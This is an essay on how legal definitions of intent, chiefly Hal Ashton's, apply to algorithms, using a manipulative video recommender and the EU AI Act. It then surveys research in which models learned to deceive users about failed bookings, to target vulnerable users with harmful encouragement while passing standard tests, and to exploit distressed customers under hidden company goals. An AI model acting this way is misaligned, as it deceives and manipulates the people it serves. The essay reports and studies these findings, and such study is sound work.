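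Ashton accepts that a surgeon may intend harm and leaves the excuse to other parts of the law, such as the defence of necessity. That is reasonable for a court, which can hear the excuse afterwards. But a surgical robot programmed never to intend serious injury would never perform surgery, so its programmer would have to write the excuses into the software as well, and Ashton does not define them.

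### Harms that are rare each time

A threshold also works badly for actions that an algorithm repeats. This example is not Ashton's. A delivery company's A-bot learns a short cut on which each trip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring a pedestrian, and it sends vans that way 50,000 times in a year. The chance of at least one injury is 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or about 99.3%, and the company should expect around five. Yet no single trip comes near the threshold, and the second route to intent does not cover the injuries either, because a successful delivery hardly ever involves one.

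If we treated the whole year's policy as one action, too many harms would count as intended. An injury would be almost certain over the year, and the A-bot would obliquely intend it if it had worked out the yearly total. An A-bot that plans one trip at a time never calculates that total, although its owner could. But a large car manufacturer can also be practically certain that somebody will die in one of its cars, and few people would say that it intends to kill.

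Ashton makes the point about repetition when he discusses recklessness, but he does not apply it to oblique intent. Recklessness fits the delivery company's case better because, under the Model Penal Code, it depends on whether the risk was "substantial and unjustifiable". A court can then ask how much time the short cut saved and whether a safer road was available, neither of which matters under the threshold C.

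### Testing for intent by guaranteeing the result

*The Reasons that Agents Act*, a later paper by Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), takes up Ashton's seven requirements for a definition of intent. Like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, they test for intent by considering what the agent would do if a result were guaranteed. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would stop if they were sure to grow anyway, so she intends their growth.

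The new definition also corrects a flaw in the 2018 definition, which counts only the best possible value of a variable as intended. An agent could therefore "intend" luck it had no way of influencing. Now an agent can intentionally cause only what its decision brings about in its own causal model.

Ward and colleagues say their definition meets all of Ashton's requirements except the one on side effects. They leave out oblique intent because they want to capture an agent's reasons for acting, and a side effect is not a reason. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. By the same reasoning, the bomber does not intend to kill the plane's passengers. Leaving out oblique intent is sensible for explaining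 behaviour, but a prosecutor who relied on this definition would lose the murder case.

Their second version of the definition requires no access to the agent's beliefs. An investigator fixes a result in the environment and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. The two versions provably agree if the agent finds the best policy after any such change and switches policy only when it strictly gains.

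Ward and colleagues first applied this test to experiments that other researchers had run on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin in front of it, the agent kept running to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. Agents that had trained on levels where the coin's position varied changed course, which suggests they had intended to get it. A full test would also have to check combinations of results, which Ward and colleagues considered infeasible.

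Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. When a user who seemed to be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues took this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get help. In another conversation, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It dropped hints until the user said the word, and kept dropping them if the user said "apple" instead.

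The test went wrong in a third case, in which GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", GPT-4 refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped helping once the user had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about, or may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Investigators often fix a result for a language model by stating it in the prompt, and that statement can change more than the result. The aspirin case has the same weakness, since aspirin may be better advice for someone who already has an ambulance coming.

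Even a perfect version of this test could not detect oblique intent. The plane's owner plants the bomb whether or not someone guarantees the deaths, and so would an owner who had never thought about the passengers. To tell these two owners apart, an investigator needs to know what each expected to happen. An A-bot that forecasts the results of its actions may have a record of what it expected, but a model-free one has no estimate of its own to compare with C.

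## A recommender that upsets its users: means, later plans and manipulation

A company runs a video platform and trains an algorithm to choose what each user watches next. Its only objective is to maximise the time people spend on the site, because that earns advertising revenue. Although nobody at the company asked it to upset users, the algorithm learns through trial and reward that some people stay far longer than usual when it shows them extreme videos that make them angry or distressed. Ashton calls this state *hyper-engagement*.

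By the failure test, the algorithm directly intends hyper-engagement, because a user who leaves early brings less reward. Ashton varies the example to show that whether the algorithm also intends the distress depends on how the distress comes about.

### Distress as a means or a by-product

Suppose the algorithm believes that users become hyper-engaged only if they are upset. Distress is then a step towards its goal, and the algorithm has *means-end intent* towards it. Ashton's definition has four conditions:

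1. The agent directly intends some other result through a course of action.
2. An action of the agent causes the result in question.
3. That action is part of the same course of action.
4. The other result cannot occur without the result in question.

The law treats means-end intent as equivalent to direct intent. In an English case from 1960, a man trying to expose corruption bribed a mayor, and the court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official.

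Taken literally, the fourth condition is too strict. A series with a cliffhanger in every episode might also keep people watching for hours, so distress may not be necessary even if the algorithm always relies on it. Similarly, a burglar who smashes a window means to smash it even if he could have forced the door instead. The condition makes sense only if it requires the step to be necessary to the plan the agent actually followed. The definition also leaves out the agent's own beliefs, although Ashton includes them in his example and lists them as a requirement.

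Now suppose that distress does not help keep users on the site, but hours of extreme video almost always leave them miserable. The algorithm would work just as well if they stayed cheerful, so it has only oblique intent towards their distress, as the plane's owner had towards the passengers' deaths. As with the unreliable bomb, this holds even if an extreme video gets only one user in twenty to keep watching.

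In a simulator, investigators could tell these cases apart by keeping the simulated users' mood steady whatever they watched. If distress is the means, extreme videos would no longer achieve the algorithm's goal, and an algorithm that predicted this would drop them. If distress is a by-product, the algorithm would keep recommending them as before.

But a real recommender records clicks and viewing time, and may have no information about feelings. It could learn that certain videos lengthen visits without representing anything like distress, in which case it is hard to say that it has any beliefs about distress. If Ashton's knowledge condition for direct intent also applies to means, a company could avoid a finding of intent by never measuring how its users feel.

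### Waiting for the right user

In another variation, the algorithm learns that people who click on certain "trigger" videos are easier to hook, and it tries to hook only them. Ashton asks whether, before anyone has clicked, it already intends to hook users. Under his definition of *ulterior intent*, the agent must foresee a situation in which it would act with intent to bring about the result, and it must already be committed to acting that way if the situation arises. The recommender meets both conditions as long as it does not change before the click.

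Ashton follows the legal scholar John Child, who argues that intentions about future conduct are always conditional. An agent can have such an intention without wanting the condition to occur or thinking it likely. In *Holloway v. United States*, a carjacker argued that he lacked the required intent because he would have killed drivers only if they refused to hand over their keys. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, although other courts have held that conditional intent was not enough for particular crimes.

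Direct intent requires a choice, so an A-bot could avoid it by manoeuvring itself into a position with only one option. The definition of ulterior intent also closes this loophole, because it lets a court or a programmer look at what the A-bot was committed to before that point.

Many A-bots act on a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. If a company stops training an A-bot and releases it, the policy no longer changes, so the A-bot seems committed to it. Ashton worries that under English law on attempts, an A-bot whose policy includes a crime in some foreseeable situation would already be committing an offence on the day it is released. He compares this to the "pre-crime" of *Minority Report*. He expects this result to cause problems, but he also thinks it would give developers an incentive to find out what their A-bots intend.

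English law probably does not go that far. The Criminal Attempts Act 1981 requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", and Ashton himself says that a plan is not enough. Someone who has resolved to hit anyone who insults him does not attempt an assault by walking into a pub. The commitment condition also has the odd consequence that a recommender retrained every night may lack ulterior intent, because it has no fixed policy, while upsetting just as many people.

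### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Ashton built the example around the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. Article 5 of the draft prohibited AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" in order to materially distort someone's behaviour, in a way that causes or is likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Ashton reads "in order to" as "with the intent to", which makes the algorithm's purpose part of the prohibition.

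On this reading, however, only the distortion of behaviour must be intended, and the harm need only be likely. If staying on the site for hours counts as distorted behaviour, the algorithm directly intends it whether distress is a means of keeping users there or a by-product. That difference would matter under a rule against upsetting people on purpose, but the draft contained no such rule.

Users can see the videos and may well notice that they are upsetting, but they cannot see why the algorithm chose them. Ashton also does not say whether that is enough to make the technique subliminal.

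Franklin, Ashton, Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act*, criticised the draft Act from a cognitive psychology perspective. They argued that it should cover other techniques besides subliminal ones, including those that change people's preferences, and that personality, as well as age or disability, can make people vulnerable. They also wanted harm to include the loss of the right to an unmanipulated opinion and the loss of a person's time, which is the one harm that a recommender trained to maximise viewing is sure to cause if it succeeds.

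The final Act, adopted in 2024, is broader in some ways. Article 5 now also covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and it applies if a system has the objective *or the effect* of materially distorting behaviour. A regulator who can prove the effect does not need to prove that anyone intended it. The preamble adds that the company need not have intended the harm.

The final text is narrower in other ways, because the system must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and the harm must be significant. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), argues that evaluators should look beyond such outcomes, because manipulation wrongs people by bypassing their judgement even if nothing bad follows.

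This makes a definition of intent less necessary than Ashton expected, but the law still partly depends on one because of the word "purposefully". If the recommender's videos are neither subliminal nor deceptive, a regulator has to show that its technique is purposefully manipulative. In guidelines from February 2025, the Commission interprets this to include techniques that objectively aim to undermine free choice, and it accepts that a system may learn them without anyone at the company intending it. The regulator then has to decide what an algorithm aims at, which Ashton's failure test is meant to determine.

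### Four ingredients of manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), by Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Hal Ashton and David Krueger, examines what it would mean for an AI system to manipulate people when its designers did not intend it to. It describes manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Ashton is listed as Henry Ashton of the University of Cambridge. Carroll and Chan led the work jointly, and the four do not say who wrote which part.

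A system has an *incentive* to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a causal diagram. If distress is the means, arrows run from the recommender's choice of video to the user's mood, from mood to viewing time, and from viewing time to reward, so the recommender has an incentive to change the user's mood. If distress is a by-product, no path to reward passes through mood, and the incentive is only to prolong viewing. Designers could give the recommender a false model in which its choices do not affect mood, but this kind of fix often makes a system less useful. For example, a program that orders maths exercises has to change what students believe in order to teach them.

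A system may never act on an incentive, perhaps because it has not had enough training to find the strategy that the incentive rewards. *Intent* is meant to identify systems that will reliably pursue their incentives. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They offer Ashton's definition as one promising way to measure this, but they loosen his "aim" condition so that the result only has to benefit the system. They also suggest changing how the system's actions affect the world and checking whether it adapts to keep its influence. The recommender would show intent to hook users if it switched to soothing videos once those kept people watching longer.

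*Covertness* depends on whether people know the specific ways a system is trying to change them. Asking them is unreliable, because they may misunderstand the system, and the question may prompt them to say yes. Researchers could instead measure how well users understand how the recommender works. The recommender's influence is probably covert by this definition, even if the videos are not subliminal, because few users would know that it selects videos because they upset people.

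*Harm* is the hardest axis to measure. One definition compares how a person fares with how they would have fared without the action, so we need to know what the user would otherwise have watched. That depends on whether the alternative is a random feed, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. People's tastes also change by themselves, and some changes are welcome. Ashton and Franklin argued in 2022 that any solution to preference manipulation must therefore take account of *meta-preferences*, meaning what people want their own preferences to be. Carroll and colleagues take up this idea by suggesting that users be asked questions such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month. If a user answers "half an hour a day" and then watches for four hours, an investigator can measure the difference, though the platform has a financial interest in ignoring the answer.

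An earlier version of the paper combined three of the axes into a definition, under which a system manipulates if it acts "as if it were pursuing an incentive" to change someone intentionally and covertly. It leaves out harm, partly because people disagree about which changes are harmful, so it also covers well-meant nudges. The recommender would count as manipulative in all of Ashton's variations, because covertly hooking users meets the definition whatever their mood.

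The words "as if" make the definition too broad, because any behaviour is consistent with some goal. The proposed remedy was to consider only goals that describe the behaviour more simply than a list of the system's actions would. A recommender that influences many kinds of users in ways that keep them watching would qualify, but one that happens to influence a single person once probably would not. The published version omits the definition.

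The paper's evidence about real recommenders is suggestive. Angry posts and clickbait spread so widely that platforms ranked them lower. We would expect them to spread this way if recommenders had learned to exploit anger. Platforms then began training for long-term engagement, partly to reduce clickbait. This gives a recommender more opportunity to change users gradually, which is harder to detect.

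Language models could learn manipulation from text on the internet, or by discovering that it helps them win a negotiation game such as Diplomacy. They could also learn it from training on human approval, which rewards whatever gets approval, including a confident tone when the answer is wrong. Carroll and colleagues concluded that nobody could rule out unintended manipulation.

### Experiments on learned manipulation

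A year later, Carroll was joint first author of an experiment that produced it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already been through safety training and behaved well in most of the scenarios. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. It also learned to tell users that their tickets were booked when the booking tool had failed.

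The closest parallel to Ashton's "trigger" videos was an experiment in which only some of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not distinguish this model from the original model.

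Safeguards helped only partly. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the lies about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking at all, for example by questioning whether the weather was good enough for a trip.

Williams and colleagues also asked the model to write out its reasoning, which they had not done during training. In that reasoning, the model often planned to manipulate or deceive users, nearly always supposedly for their own good. They note that this would be evidence of intent if the written reasoning reflected how the model reached its answers, but earlier research gives reason to doubt that it does. Better evidence comes from a comparison in which they changed only the user's described character traits. The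 model's behaviour changed too, which shows that it was responding to vulnerability but does not show that it foresaw what its advice would do.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a weaker effect when models competed for an audience. Two models, Qwen and Llama, each wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts, and twenty simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained each model on its winning texts. Harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, though it was often rare to begin with. In the clearest case, Qwen's posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's posts also became more popular, but their disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in votes, which came from Llama, with a 22.3% rise in disinformation,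 which came from Qwen, and so makes the trade-off look clearer than it was.

El and Zou trained some copies only to imitate the winning texts, and others also to predict what the audience would think of both the winning and losing texts. Harmful content rose by similar amounts, on average, under the two methods. A model that has learned to predict its audience comes closer to meeting Ashton's foreseeability condition, so two models could do similar damage while only one meets his definition of intent.

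These experiments trained models on simulated people, though in a separate check of the sales task, human participants preferred the trained Llama's text in 520 of 925 comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues studied 10,101 real people, but they gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in its instructions instead of training it to manipulate. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of its replies contained manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, when the researchers told it to use them, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. Both versions changed people's opinions more than printed arguments did, and the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect. Under Article 5, evidence that a system used a manipulative technique therefore does not prove that the technique had an effect.

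Companies can give customer-service chatbots hidden goals in the same way. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on everyday decisions. In one, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a hidden goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When the airline instructed it to promote the voucher, the model cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

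Fourteen of the models pursued such goals, and twelve used customers' distress or money troubles to do so. Among the nine open models, a plain instruction to get the customer to choose an option increased this kind of exploitation by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. For customers short of money, the difference was 10.4 points. The models found these means themselves, since the instruction gave only the goal. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, which pushed the company's preferred option in at most 2.1% of its replies, however the researchers worded the instruction.
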